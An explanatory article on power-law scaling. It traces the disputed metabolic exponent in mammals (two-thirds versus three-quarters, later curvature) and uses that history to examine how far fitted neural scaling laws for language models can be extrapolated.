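# When Power Laws Stop Holding: Biological Scaling and the Extrapolation of Neural Scaling Laws

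## Power laws in biology and in machine learning

A power law relates two quantities by the formula y = a·x^b, where the constant a sets the level and the exponent b determines the proportional change in y for a given proportional change in x. Biologists have used power laws for more than a century to approximate how an animal's energy use, heart rate and lifespan vary with its mass. More recently, AI developers have fitted them to how a system's error falls as its size, its training data and the computation used to train it grow. In both fields, people use the fitted relation to predict cases that nobody has measured.

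### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Taking the logarithm of both sides of y = a·x^b gives log y = log a + b·log x. A power law is therefore a straight line of slope b on a plot where both axes are logarithmic, meaning that each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by ten.

Suppose that energy use rises as the three-quarters power of body mass, the exponent that the physiologist Max Kleiber made famous in the 1930s. An animal 100 times heavier than another then uses about 32 times as much energy (100^0.75). A one-kilogram mammal at rest typically uses about 70 kilocalories a day, so a 100-kilogram mammal at rest would use about 2,200, compared with 7,000 if energy use were proportional to mass. The larger mammal therefore uses less than a third as much energy per kilogram.

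That calculation gives the same result from any starting mass. Going from 10 grams to one kilogram also multiplies energy use by 32, and so does going from one tonne to 100. Physicists call this property scale invariance. A true power law has no special size at which anything changes, which is much of the reason people are tempted to extend one. If the line is straight over the range they have measured, the formula gives them no reason to expect a bend beyond it.

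With this formula, a small error in the exponent also produces a larger error in the prediction as the range of masses grows. The main historical alternative to three-quarters is two-thirds, the exponent one would expect if energy use were proportional to body surface area. For a hundredfold difference in mass, the two exponents predict that energy use differs by factors of 32 and 22, and scattered data might not distinguish them. For a millionfold difference, the predicted factors are about 32,000 and 10,000.

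### Relations and distributions

A different kind of power law describes how often each value of a single quantity occurs. A quantity has a power-law distribution if the probability of a value x is proportional to x^−α, so small values are common and enormous ones are rare but not negligible. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives city populations, earthquake intensities and the sizes of power outages as candidates. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 people in the 2000 census, but this average is of little use because so many people live in cities hundreds of times larger.

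Claims of this kind need their own tests. Clauset and colleagues showed that a common method, fitting a line to a histogram on logarithmic axes, can give badly wrong exponents. They generated 10,000 artificial values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Lines fitted to the histograms gave exponents of 1.5 or less, while maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed values most probable, recovered 2.5. They also recommend checking whether a power law is a plausible fit, and then whether another distribution, such as the log-normal, fits better. They examined 24 real data sets that researchers had thought followed power laws, and several failed these checks. White, Enquist and Green (2016), in *On estimating the exponent of power-law frequency distributions*, likewise found maximum likelihood the most accurate method for ecological data, and concluded that several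 published results should be re-examined.

The data here pair each animal's mass with its metabolic rate, and each trained model's size with its error. Fitting a line to the logarithms of such pairs is a reasonable start, and the warning about histograms does not apply. However, the slope may change with scale, or the line may not hold beyond the sizes in the sample.

### Body mass and basal metabolic rate

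Allometry is the study of how an organism's traits change with its body size, usually not in direct proportion. Julian Huxley and Georges Teissier coined the term in 1936, according to *Phylogenetic allometric scaling of near basal breathing frequency*. Its standard equation is the power law B = B₀·M^b, where B is the trait and M is body mass. If b is 1, the trait grows in direct proportion to mass. When B is metabolic rate, the energy an organism uses per unit of time, b is typically below 1. Ribeiro and Pereira (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Scaling Laws in Biological Systems*, report that living things span about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in mass, from single cells to the largest mammals, so the equation can be tested over a very wide range.

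Digestion, exercise and cold all raise an animal's metabolic rate. To compare a shrew with a cow, physiologists therefore use the basal metabolic rate, which is the energy used per unit time by a resting, fasting adult animal that is neither heating nor cooling itself. The animal must also be awake and not pregnant or producing milk. *Optimal housing temperatures for mice to mimic the thermal environment of humans* reports that true basal rates are almost impossible to get from mice, because a fast long enough to empty the gut changes how they behave. The researchers instead used a resting rate, without ensuring that the mice had fasted.

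An allometric law describes a central tendency, and individual species can fall far from it even when measurements are careful. In *The contribution of metabolic theory to ecology*, Clarke (2025) plots 69 species of bony fish around a line of slope 0.78 and stresses how widely they vary about it. He also notes that no theory gives the value of B₀, which differs between warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals and has to come from data.

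### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training runs batches of examples through the network and adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the error. A language model trains on text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and learns to predict the next token. Its loss, which measures the error of these predictions, is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of about 1.95.

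Size here can mean the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D), or compute (C), which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. Two of the six run the token through the network (a multiplication and an addition for each parameter), and the other four work out the adjustments to the parameters.

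The most widely used formula for the loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the study that produced the model Chinchilla:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the irreducible loss, the part that the law says no amount of scale removes. Text is not fully predictable, and even an ideal predictor would make errors.
- A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model. It is what a perfectly trained network with N parameters would still lose to the ideal predictor.
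- B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since the network sees only D tokens and takes a limited number of steps.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to the final losses of their training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Doubling the parameters would cut the model-size term, A/N^α, by a fifth, but would lower the total loss by less than one per cent. If N grows without limit while D stays fixed, the loss levels off at E + B/D^β, so both have to grow for the loss to approach E.

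The formula can also be used to decide how to divide compute between parameters and tokens. For a fixed C, more parameters mean fewer tokens, and loss is lowest where the same small percentage increase in either would reduce it by the same amount, that is, where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. A model trained at that point is compute-optimal. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues used this method to estimate these exponents at 0.46 and 0.54, so ten times the compute calls for roughly 2.9 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens.

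Recent papers still use this form. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits it to a different kind of language model, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) uses it to test less compute-intensive ways of choosing which runs to train.

L(N,D) is not strictly a power law, because it adds a constant, E, to penalties that are each power laws. On logarithmic axes, the loss flattens as it nears E, and only the excess over E keeps a constant slope. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a wrong estimate of E also distorts the fitted exponent.

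### Inside and outside the fitted range

The fitted range of a law is the span of scales in the data used to estimate it. Extrapolation means using the law to predict values outside that range. Suppose someone measures y at x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, fits a straight line to the logarithms, and later measures y at x = 1 million and 1 billion. The fitted range is 1 to 1,000, so using the line to predict the later measurements is extrapolation.

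| x | Measured y | Straight-line fit | Error of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 9.92 | −0.8% |
| 10 | 7.37 | 7.43 | +0.7% |
| 100 | 5.51 | 5.56 | +0.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.19 | 4.16 | −0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.13 | 1.74 | −18% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.40 | 0.73 | −48% |

The fitted line has a slope of −0.126. Within the fitted range, its error is always below 1 per cent, so ordinary measurement error could hide it completely. The error reaches 18 per cent at a factor of a thousand beyond the range, and at a factor of a billion beyond it, the line predicts about half the true value.

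The numbers come from y = 1 + 9·x^−0.15, a power law plus a floor of 1. Someone who knew about the floor could subtract 1 from every measurement, get a straight line of slope −0.15 on log-log axes, and extend it to any x. The four points are little help in discovering the floor, because the wrong formula fits them almost as well as the right one. The two formulas' predictions differ enough to matter only where there are no data.

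The local exponent is the slope of a log-log curve at one point, and it is constant only if the relation is a true power law. A gradual change in the local exponent is called curvature. Here the exponent goes from about −0.13 between 1 and 10 to −0.12 between 100 and 1,000 and −0.08 at a million.

A break is a change of exponent or level over a narrow range of scale, or between one kind of system and another. If the four points had instead lain exactly on the fitted line and the exponent had halved at x = 10,000, the value at x = 1,000,000 would have been 2.33 rather than the predicted 1.74. Data from the fitted range can reveal curvature if the sample is large and precise enough, but they cannot reveal a break beyond that range.

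In biology, a straight line fit a small sample but not larger ones. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, notes that Kleiber's 13 measurements lay close to a line of slope 0.75. In two later collections of 391 and 619 mammal species, the slope increases with body mass.

Dodds (2013), in the lecture slides *Scaling*, offers a rule of thumb for how wide a fitted range should be: a power law is most trustworthy when it holds over three or more orders of magnitude in both variables, and very dubious when it covers less than one in both. Neural scaling laws are hard to judge by this rule because they can cover a wide range in one variable and a narrow range in the other. Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of parameters over six orders of magnitude, but with their exponent of 0.076, the loss falls by less than a factor of three. Considerable curvature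 can be hard to see in a line that shallow. A better check is a held-out test, which compares the law with data not used to fit it, preferably from larger scales.

### Why people extend these laws

The most immediate reason to extrapolate neural scaling laws is money. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that developers can usually afford to train their largest models only once, so they have to choose the model size and the amount of data in advance. To do this, they carry out a series of training runs of increasing size, called a scaling ladder, fit a law to the results, and use it to choose the settings for a run far larger than any on the ladder. Biologists also extrapolate, and *Linking scaling laws* (2019) describes a growing use of body-mass laws to predict the effects of global environmental problems.

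Other uses require extrapolating further from the data. A forecaster can estimate when models will gain an ability by combining a scaling law with guesses about how fast training compute will grow and what loss the ability requires. Safety planners want to know roughly what the next model will be able to do before it exists, because tests and safeguards take time to prepare. An error of a few per cent in predicted loss may be tolerable when setting a training budget, but its effect on a forecast of when a model could carry out a dangerous task is harder to determine, since that forecast also depends on how the task relates to the loss.

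Most specialists would claim less for these power laws than the word "law" suggests. Zhao calls neural scaling laws planning tools and empirical regularities, which hold while the architecture, data and training method stay comparable. *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* similarly describes allometric equations as useful but imperfect approximations. Neither description rules out extending a fitted power law beyond its range, and developers could not plan large training runs without doing so. The question is which quantities can justifiably be extrapolated, how far, and on what evidence that the exponent will hold.

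## How the three-quarters exponent was fitted and disputed

The three-quarters exponent began as a correction to an older law with an exponent of two-thirds. Biologists accepted the new value for most of the twentieth century based on fairly little data. Once they had larger datasets, they disagreed about which exponent was right, and later about whether mammals have a single exponent at all.

### The surface law

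The older two-thirds law came from geometry. If an animal doubles in length without changing shape, its surface area rises fourfold and its volume eightfold. Area therefore grows as the two-thirds power of volume, and of mass M if density stays the same. A resting animal loses heat mainly through its surface, and to keep a steady temperature it must produce heat as fast as it loses it. On this argument, metabolic rate should grow as M^(2/3).

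In *Body size and metabolism* (1932), Kleiber dates the first clear statement of this "surface law" to 1839. Its best-known evidence came from the physiologist Max Rubner, who reported in 1883 that the metabolic rate of resting dogs, divided by their surface area, did not depend on their mass. Rubner studied seven dogs, the heaviest about ten times the mass of the lightest. A modern regression on his figures gives an exponent of 0.61 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 0.68). This is compatible with two-thirds, but a tenfold range of mass within one species is weak evidence for a law about animals in general. Even so, according to Whitfield in *Moving the Line*, the surface law was dogma by the late 1920s.

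### Kleiber's 13 data points

The University of California's campus at Davis had hired Kleiber to measure the metabolism of cattle. A rule relating metabolism to size would help farmers calculate how much feed an animal needs. Kleiber's 1932 paper used 13 average values, for animals from 0.15 to 679 kilograms, and the fitted exponent was 0.74. Over that range, changing the exponent from two-thirds to three-quarters only doubles the predicted ratio of the largest animal's energy use to the smallest's. However, the points lay so close to the fitted line that they appeared to rule out two-thirds.

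By 1961 Kleiber had settled on 70·M^0.75 kilocalories a day, with mass in kilograms, as Smil (2000) recounts in *Laying down the law*. According to *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates*, three-quarters was at first an approximation convenient for slide rules, and nobody took it for a law of nature. A mass can be raised to the power 0.75 by cubing it and taking the square root twice, whereas 0.738 requires a table of logarithms or a special scale. The rounding changes the predicted ratio of metabolic rates between Kleiber's largest and smallest animals by about 11 per cent. This hardly matters for feeding cattle, but it becomes more important when theorists treat three-quarters as an exact constant and try to derive it.

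### How independent the confirmations were

Two later compilations seemed to confirm the result. In 1945 the physiologist Samuel Brody published a table of 67 mammals with an exponent of 0.73. In 1960 Hemmingsen assembled data on organisms from single cells to large mammals and concluded that three-quarters held very widely. The physiologist Knut Schmidt-Nielsen wrote in 1984 that it was "overwhelmingly certain" that the exponent for mammals was not 0.67, a remark that Savage, Gillooly and colleagues (2004) quote in *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology*.

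In *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* (2001), Dodds, Rothman and Weitz found that 32 of Brody's 67 data points were artificial. Brody had calculated most of them from earlier empirical equations and adjusted a few for the animals' activity. The remaining 35 mammals give an exponent of 0.72, so the artificial points did not change it much. But they made the evidence look stronger than it was, because a point calculated from an equation lies on that equation's line.

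Hemmingsen's work on mammals was even weaker confirmation. He had only 15 data points, most of them from Brody's work, and he drew a line with a slope of 0.73, "as established by Kleiber and also by Brody", rather than fitting one to the data. Counting Kleiber, Brody and Hemmingsen as three separate measurements of the mammalian exponent therefore counts some of the same evidence more than once. When the biologist John Prothero re-examined Hemmingsen's result for single-celled organisms, the exponent ranged from about 0.60 to 0.75 depending on which organisms he included.

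### Different exponents above and below 10 kilograms

Heusner's 1991 compilation, the largest mammal data set that Dodds and colleagues examined, covers 391 species. Half of them weigh less than 158 grams, roughly the mass of the smallest animal in Kleiber's sample, and only 29 weigh more than 20 kilograms. Applying Kleiber's line to mammals in general therefore means extrapolating for about half of these species, mostly downwards to animals such as mice and shrews.

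Dodds and colleagues split each data set at 10 kilograms and fitted the two parts separately. The numbers of data points are in parentheses.

| Data | Below 10 kg | Above 10 kg | All masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiber, 1932 | 0.667 (5) | 0.754 (8) | 0.738 (13) |
| Brody, 1945, without artificial points | 0.709 (26) | 0.760 (9) | 0.718 (35) |
| Heusner, 1991 | 0.668 (357) | 0.877 (34) | 0.710 (391) |

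The exponent is higher for the larger animals in every row, including Kleiber's own. The overall figure of 0.710 for Heusner's species lies between the exponents for small and large mammals, describes neither group, and would change if the sample had a different share of large animals. This largely explains why Kleiber, with eight of his 13 points above 10 kilograms, got a higher exponent than Heusner, who had 34 of 391.

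The researchers then tested two-thirds and three-quarters directly, rejecting an exponent if chance would produce such a large discrepancy less than 1 per cent of the time. For Heusner's mammals below 10 kilograms, they rejected three-quarters, but two-thirds passed easily. They rejected both values for the mammals above 10 kilograms and neither for Kleiber's five small animals. For 398 species of birds, the estimated exponent was 0.664, and they again rejected only three-quarters.

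A second test used the residuals, or the distances of the points from a line with the proposed slope. If the exponent is right, the residuals should not rise or fall systematically with mass. For mammals up to 10 kilograms, the trend disappeared at an exponent of about 0.665. For all mammals together, an exponent of two-thirds passed this test, although it had failed the first. The results probably differ because the second test uses only the rank order of the values, which gives the few very large species little influence.

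Dodds and colleagues recommended two-thirds as the null hypothesis, the value to assume until data reject it, because it follows from simple geometry. They did not propose it as a new law to replace the old one, and they concluded that no single exponent explained the data for mammals as a whole.

### Temperature, digestion and ancestry

In 2003 the physiologists Craig White and Roger Seymour questioned the measurements themselves. Their analysis began with 619 species and adjusted for digestive state, body temperature and ancestry, all of which could distort the exponent.

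Basal metabolic rate must be measured in a fasting animal, but large plant-eaters take a long time to empty their guts. Food takes about 12 hours on average to pass through a 20-gram herbivore and nearly three days to pass through a 500-kilogram one, and the last of a meal can take four times as long as the average. Researchers typically fast such animals for no more than 72 hours, so a cow is probably still digesting when it is measured, which raises its recorded rate. Because cows are near the top of the mass range, this makes the fitted line steeper. White and Seymour excluded even-toed hoofed mammals, kangaroos and their relatives, and rabbits and hares. They also excluded shrews, which may be unable to fast and rest at the same time.

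The remaining species gave an exponent of 0.686. Larger mammals tend to be slightly warmer, and warmth speeds up metabolism, so White and Seymour adjusted each metabolic rate to a body temperature of 36.2°C. This lowered the exponent to 0.675 ± 0.013, which is statistically indistinguishable from two-thirds. To account for shared ancestry, they averaged the species within each genus, family and order, repeated the fit at each level, and got similar results.

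The digestive argument applies especially to the early studies, because large herbivores make up about 5 per cent of mammal species but about 31 per cent of Kleiber's data and 39 per cent of Brody's. White and Seymour later compared studies published since 1984 and found that those with a larger share of these animals tended to report higher exponents. The animals' size could also explain this correlation. If the exponent is higher among large mammals for reasons unrelated to digestion, removing large herbivores would lower the overall exponent even if they had all fasted properly.

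### Averaging within size classes

Savage and colleagues replied in 2004. Several of them had helped develop the theory that derives three-quarters from the branching of blood vessels, so they had a stake in the answer. They combined the data sets used in the dispute, corrected transcription errors and misplaced decimal points, and ended up with 626 species. A line fitted to all of them had a slope of 0.712, with a confidence interval of 0.699 to 0.724, which excludes both two-thirds and three-quarters.

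They argued that this figure was biased because 477 of the 626 species weighed less than a kilogram. They therefore grouped the species into size classes, each covering about a 26 per cent increase in mass, and averaged the species in each class. The line through the averages for the 52 occupied classes had a slope of 0.737, with an interval of 0.711 to 0.762, which includes three-quarters and excludes two-thirds.

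Averaging within size classes is reasonable for describing how metabolism changes across the full range of sizes, but not for describing the typical mammal. It gives a class that contains only an elephant as much influence as one that contains dozens of species of mice. If one straight line held at all sizes, this reweighting would change the slope little. But giving large mammals more weight raises the exponent, as one would expect if the line bends upwards, and Kolokotrones and colleagues later fitted a curve to such data for that reason.

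Savage and colleagues also criticised White and Seymour's adjustments, calculating that the temperature correction could account for only 0.02 of the 0.08 difference between the two exponents. They pointed out that the exclusions had removed most of the smallest and largest mammals and cut the range of masses from 5.5 orders of magnitude to 4.5. The analysis of taxonomic orders was left with only 17 averages, spanning 2.5 orders of magnitude. These are fair objections to the precision of the result, but they do not show that the excluded animals had been fasting.

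The reply also covered rates other than basal metabolism. Field metabolic rate, the average energy use of animals living in the wild, had an exponent of 0.749. Heart rate fell as mass to the power −0.251, and the mean of a large collection of published exponents for biological rates was 0.749. This is good evidence that exponents near multiples of one-quarter are common in biology, but it is less useful for deciding the basal exponent, since different rates can scale differently. For example, the exponent for maximal metabolic rate during exercise in the same paper was 0.828, with an interval that excluded three-quarters.

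*Allometric exponents support a 3/4‐power scaling law* also supports the higher value. It analyses 22 published exponents, finds means of 0.72 for mammals and 0.73 for birds, and concludes that three-quarters is significantly more probable than two-thirds. It compares only those two candidates. Studies of mammals also reuse many of the same measurements, so the 22 exponents carry less information than 22 independent experiments would. Savage and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the mammal data can yield any exponent from two-thirds to three-quarters, depending on which data one includes and how one analyses them.

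### Related species

Ordinary regression treats each species as independent evidence, even though close relatives inherit similar sizes and metabolic rates. Rodents make up 179 of Heusner's 391 species, so if their common ancestor had an unusual metabolism, the regression would in effect count it 179 times. Dodds and colleagues checked this by fitting rodents separately from other small mammals and found exponents of 0.681 and 0.675. An excess of rodents therefore does not explain the low exponent below 10 kilograms.

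Fitting one line to distinct groups can also produce a slope that neither group has. The two-thirds exponent reported for birds may have arisen this way, from fits that ignored ancestry. Savage and colleagues note that perching birds have higher metabolic rates than other birds of the same mass, and that most of them are smaller. Each group has an exponent of about 0.72 to 0.75 when analysed alone, but a single line through both is flatter because the perching birds raise its lower end.

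Savage and colleagues argued that averaging within size classes largely solves this problem for mammals, because close relatives are usually similar in size and so tend to fall into the same class. Two other common methods use the evolutionary tree, which theirs does not. Independent contrasts replaces the values for species with differences between related branches of the tree. Phylogenetic generalised least squares estimates how strongly relatives resemble one another and allows for that resemblance when fitting the line.

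When White and Seymour later applied both methods to their own data, their result changed. In *Phylogenetically Informed Analysis of the Allometry of Mammalian Basal Metabolic Rate* (White, Blackburn and Seymour, 2009), most exponents differed significantly from both 0.67 and 0.75. The exponents also differed between lineages, and the paper concludes that no single value is adequate. *Phylogeny and metabolic scaling in mammals* reached the same conclusion for both basal and field metabolic rates, finding an exponent of three-quarters in some lineages, two-thirds in some, and neither in others.

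That study also shows that correcting for ancestry can do harm. Analyses that ignored the evolutionary tree gave erroneous slopes in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for independent contrasts, a method that assumes relatives resemble one another strongly. Researchers therefore need to measure the resemblance before deciding how much to correct for it. Hulbert (2014), in *A sceptics view*, concludes more generally that allometry is a technique for describing relative change, not a biological law, and that no universal exponent exists.

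### Errors in body mass

Least-squares regression chooses the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. It assumes that the horizontal values, here the masses, contain no error. If they do contain error, the fitted line tends to be too flat, as a simulation in *Allometric exponents support a 3/4‐power scaling law* confirmed. A supporter of the three-quarters exponent could therefore argue that exponents around 0.70 are underestimates.

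The usual alternative to least squares is reduced major axis regression, which allows for scatter in both variables. It divides the least-squares slope by the correlation coefficient, which is below 1, so the resulting slope is always steeper. For the 626 species, it raises the exponent from 0.712 to about 0.73. With data as tight as Kleiber's, the two methods give nearly the same exponent.

Savage and colleagues kept least squares for the mammals because errors in mass are much smaller than errors in metabolic rate. Heusner's published variances imply that random errors in the recorded masses would typically have to be a factor of about 1.8 in either direction to flatten a true exponent of 0.75 to the 0.710 observed in his data. Actual weighing errors are much smaller than that. Most of the scatter around the line comes from real differences between species of the same mass, so a method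 that treats much of it as error in mass will overcorrect.

### The objection to logarithms

In 2008, Gary Packard and Geoffrey Birchard raised a more fundamental objection. Nearly everyone in the dispute had taken logarithms, fitted a straight line and converted the result back into a power law. Packard and Birchard argued that this procedure distorts the relation, and that researchers should fit the power law directly to metabolic rates in watts and masses in grams.

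The two procedures give different results because they weight errors differently. A fit on a logarithmic scale gives a 10 per cent error the same weight for any animal, while a fit on the original scale weights errors by their size in watts. A 10 per cent error for a 100-kilogram mammal is about 32 times as large in watts as for a one-kilogram mammal, and its square is about 1,000 times as large, so a fit on the original scale depends almost entirely on the biggest animals.

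Packard and Birchard fitted the 52 averages from the 2004 study both ways. The line through the logarithms had a slope of 0.737, as before, but the direct fit gave an exponent of 0.909. They found that the elephant dominated the calculation and removed it as an outlier. The exponents were then 0.728 for the logarithms and 0.686 for the direct fit. They also showed that the line through the logarithms predicted metabolic rates well below the measured ones for the largest remaining mammals.

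The main reply is that metabolic rates scatter around the fitted line in proportion to their size. Dodds and colleagues had found that the scatter for small mammals was roughly log-normal, with species typically differing from the line by a factor of about 1.4 at any mass. With scatter like this, fitting the logarithms gives each species a sensible weight. Packard and Birchard's own direct fit failed the statistical tests for normal and constant scatter, and its scatter grew with body mass, as proportional variation would produce. Their method is also hard to trust because removing one species lowers the exponent from 0.909 to 0.686, a change almost three times the gap between the disputed exponents.

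Part of their criticism still holds despite this reply. They plotted the residuals from the logarithmic fit and found a curved pattern, so a straight line was the wrong shape for these data even after the transformation. A straight line on logarithmic axes also predicts the geometric mean, which is about 6 per cent lower than the ordinary average when the scatter is log-normal and of the size that Dodds and colleagues measured. This affects the law's coefficient but not its exponent.

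### What a very high R² shows

R² here is the share of the variation in the logarithm of metabolic rate that a fitted line accounts for. It is 0.999 for Kleiber's 13 points and 0.95 for the 626 species of the 2004 study. Body mass therefore predicts most of the difference in metabolic rate between a shrew and an elephant, and it gives a useful first estimate of an animal's energy use.

A high R² is weak evidence for any particular exponent. The masses in these data sets cover such a wide range that any line with roughly the right slope will account for nearly all the variation. Calculated from Heusner's variances, R² is 0.953 for the best-fitting exponent, 0.710, and 0.949 for both three-quarters and two-thirds when only the level of the line is adjusted. Yet Dodds and colleagues tested these two exponents directly and rejected both for Heusner's full data set, with odds against chance of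 more than 100,000 to one. In a data set published by the physiologist Heinz Bartels in 1982, the correlation between mass and metabolic rate was 0.99 both for all of the roughly 85 species, with an exponent of 0.66, and for the species above 260 grams, with an exponent of 0.76.

Kleiber's points also scattered very little, which narrowed the confidence interval around his slope. His averages typically lay within about 7 per cent of the line, compared with about 40 per cent for the 626 species. White and Seymour later called his selection of data fortuitous, because the points lay so close to the line that removing any of the species changed it little. The narrow interval that seemed to exclude two-thirds therefore described the animals in his sample much better than it described mammals in general. Hui and Jackson (2007) cite a later estimate by White and Seymour that it takes about 150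 species to tell two-thirds from three-quarters.

A high R² also can't rule out a bend. The straight line fitted earlier to four points from a power law with a floor has an R² of 0.9994, at least as high as Kleiber's, yet its predictions are badly wrong far outside the fitted range. Plotting the residuals against size is a better check, because a bend produces a systematic pattern in them even when it is too small to lower R² noticeably.

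## Curvature: a metabolic exponent that depends on body size

If the exponent rises with body mass, the dispute between two-thirds and three-quarters has no single answer. Dodds and colleagues found higher exponents for mammals above 10 kilograms. Later researchers replaced the straight line with a curve, which fits the measured mammals somewhat better and gives very different predictions for animals larger than those in the data.

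### Exponents by size class

In 2005 Painter divided White and Seymour's 619 mammal species into three size classes and fitted a line to each. The exponent was 0.65 for the 382 species below 200 grams, 0.72 for the 206 species between 200 grams and 10 kilograms, and 0.90 for the 31 species above that. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the smallest class (0.61 to 0.69) and the largest (0.71 to 1.10) do not overlap, which shows that large mammals have a higher exponent than small ones. However, the interval for the largest class is wide enough to include both three-quarters and 1 (direct proportion to mass).

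Painter explained the rise by adding up tissues. The layers of living cells that cover the skin and line the gut grow roughly in line with the body's surface area, and brain mass grows as about the 0.73 power of body mass. Muscle, bone and heart grow almost in proportion to body mass. Cells of most types also use less energy per gram in larger species. Combining published measurements of these trends gave a formula with two terms:

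B = a·M^0.57 + c·M^0.86

The first term covers the surface layers and the brain, and the second covers the bulkier tissues. A sum of two power laws with different exponents is not a power law. The first term matters most in small mammals and the second in large ones, so the local exponent rises from near 0.57 towards 0.86 as body size increases. The formula has two constants to fit, a and c, the same number as a single power law, but its sum of squared errors for the 619 species was about 4 per cent lower.

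### The quadratic fit

The best-known evidence for curvature comes from Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues (2010), in *Curvature in metabolic scaling*. They used a compilation by the biologist Brian McNab, who had accepted only measurements made under basal conditions. It covers 637 mammal species. They left out the orca, in case such a large animal had too much influence on the fit, and fitted this equation to the other 636:

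log₁₀ B = −1.5078 + 0.5400x + 0.0322x²

Here B is in watts and x is the base-10 logarithm of mass in grams. Without the last term, this would be a power law with an exponent of 0.54. The local exponent is the derivative, 0.5400 + 0.0644x, so it rises by about 0.06 with every tenfold increase in mass. It is 0.60 for a 10-gram mammal, 0.73 at one kilogram and 0.86 at 100 kilograms.

Kolokotrones and colleagues also fitted a version with a term for body temperature to the 447 species whose temperatures they could find. Its local exponent rises from 0.57 to 0.87 over the range of the data. Painter's earlier quadratic fits to two other compilations had similar curvature, with coefficients of 0.030 and 0.038 for the squared term.

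The squared term raises the share of variation explained only from 95.8 to 96.1 per cent, accounting for about 7 per cent of what the straight line left unexplained. The gain is small because the line and the curve nearly coincide for medium-sized mammals, and because species of the same mass differ considerably in metabolic rate, which no formula based on mass alone can explain. The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the coefficient is six times its standard error. The curvature remained when the researchers controlled for ancestry, habitat, climate and diet, and when they repeated the analysis on two other datasets. Adding a cubic term did not significantly improve the fit.

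They then tested both fits on two animals left out of the fitting, the orca and the Asian elephant. The curve predicted both well, but the straight line did not. This is a held-out test at larger scales, though with only two animals. The elephant's value came from an older compilation rather than McNab's, and if the animal had not fully fasted, that value would be too high, which would favour the curve.

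### How curvature accounts for the earlier disagreement

A straight line fitted to curved data has about the same slope as the curve at the sample's average log mass. On the 636-species curve, the local exponent is two-thirds at about 93 grams and three-quarters at about 1.8 kilograms. Samples centred on mice and voles will therefore tend to support the surface law, and those centred on rabbits Kleiber's law.

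Kolokotrones and colleagues checked this against eight earlier analyses, whose exponents ranged from about 0.64 to 0.74. They could predict these exponents from the curve and the average, spread and skew of each sample's log masses. Data sets with fewer large mammals gave lower exponents. This pattern also fits the 2004 analysis, where averaging within size classes raised the exponent.

In a similar earlier calculation, Painter fitted the two-term formula to White and Seymour's species, used it to predict metabolic rates for the body masses of Kleiber's animals, and then fitted a straight line to those predictions. The slope was 0.73, or 0.74 when the two exponents in the formula were also free to vary. The calculation used none of Kleiber's measured metabolic rates, so the sizes of his animals are enough to explain why he found an exponent near three-quarters.

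Curvature does not explain every low exponent. In *The relationship between body mass and field metabolic rate*, Hudson, Isaac and Reuman (2013) studied the energy use of individual wild animals and found an average exponent close to two-thirds for mammals. Their sample covered a range of masses similar to that of the 2010 study, so a shortage of large animals cannot explain the low exponent.

### MacKay's objection

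The mathematician Niall MacKay objected to the quadratic in 2011 and again in *Of Bombs and Boats and Mice and Men* (MacKay, 2012). He points out that one can take the logarithm only of a pure number, so "log M" is the logarithm of the ratio between M and a chosen unit, here one gram. Changing the unit in a power law changes the constant a but not the exponent, whereas in a quadratic it also changes the middle coefficient. That coefficient is 0.540 for mass in grams and 0.733 for mass in kilograms, and with a unit of about four billionths of a gram the middle term disappears. Because the value depends on the unit, 0.54 should not be read as "the" exponent.

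MacKay also argued that a good quadratic fit means nothing in itself. A short piece of a parabola far from its turning point is almost straight, so a quadratic can match any straight line as closely as one likes.

Deeds, Savage and Fontana (2011), three of the four researchers on the 2010 study, replied that their conclusion depended only on the coefficient of the squared term, which is the same in any unit. They had used the quadratic to detect a bend, and did not need a physical reason for the quadratic form. MacKay had suggested fitting a straight line first, then looking for a curve in the residuals. They answered that this method must fit worse than estimating all the coefficients together, and would make the curvature look less significant than it is.

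The reply is convincing on whether the data curve. If they lay along a straight line, a quadratic would still fit, but the coefficient of its squared term would be indistinguishable from zero. Bueno and López-Urrutia (2014), in *Scaling up the curvature of mammalian metabolism*, avoided the problem of units by comparing the curvature of different traits with a form of quadratic regression whose results do not depend on the unit of mass. In separate quadratic fits, they found significant curvature in seven of eight mammalian traits, including field metabolic rate and lifespan, but not in population density. For traits measured on whole populations, the curvature was no longer significant after they accounted for temperature or ancestry.

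MacKay's objection is stronger against extrapolation. Unlike a power law, the quadratic has a turning point, at about four billionths of a gram. Below that mass, the formula predicts that metabolic rate rises as organisms get smaller. Bacteria are far lighter than that, but smaller bacteria do not use more energy. The turning point has no biological meaning, which is a reason to distrust the formula at large masses as well.

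### Which animals show it

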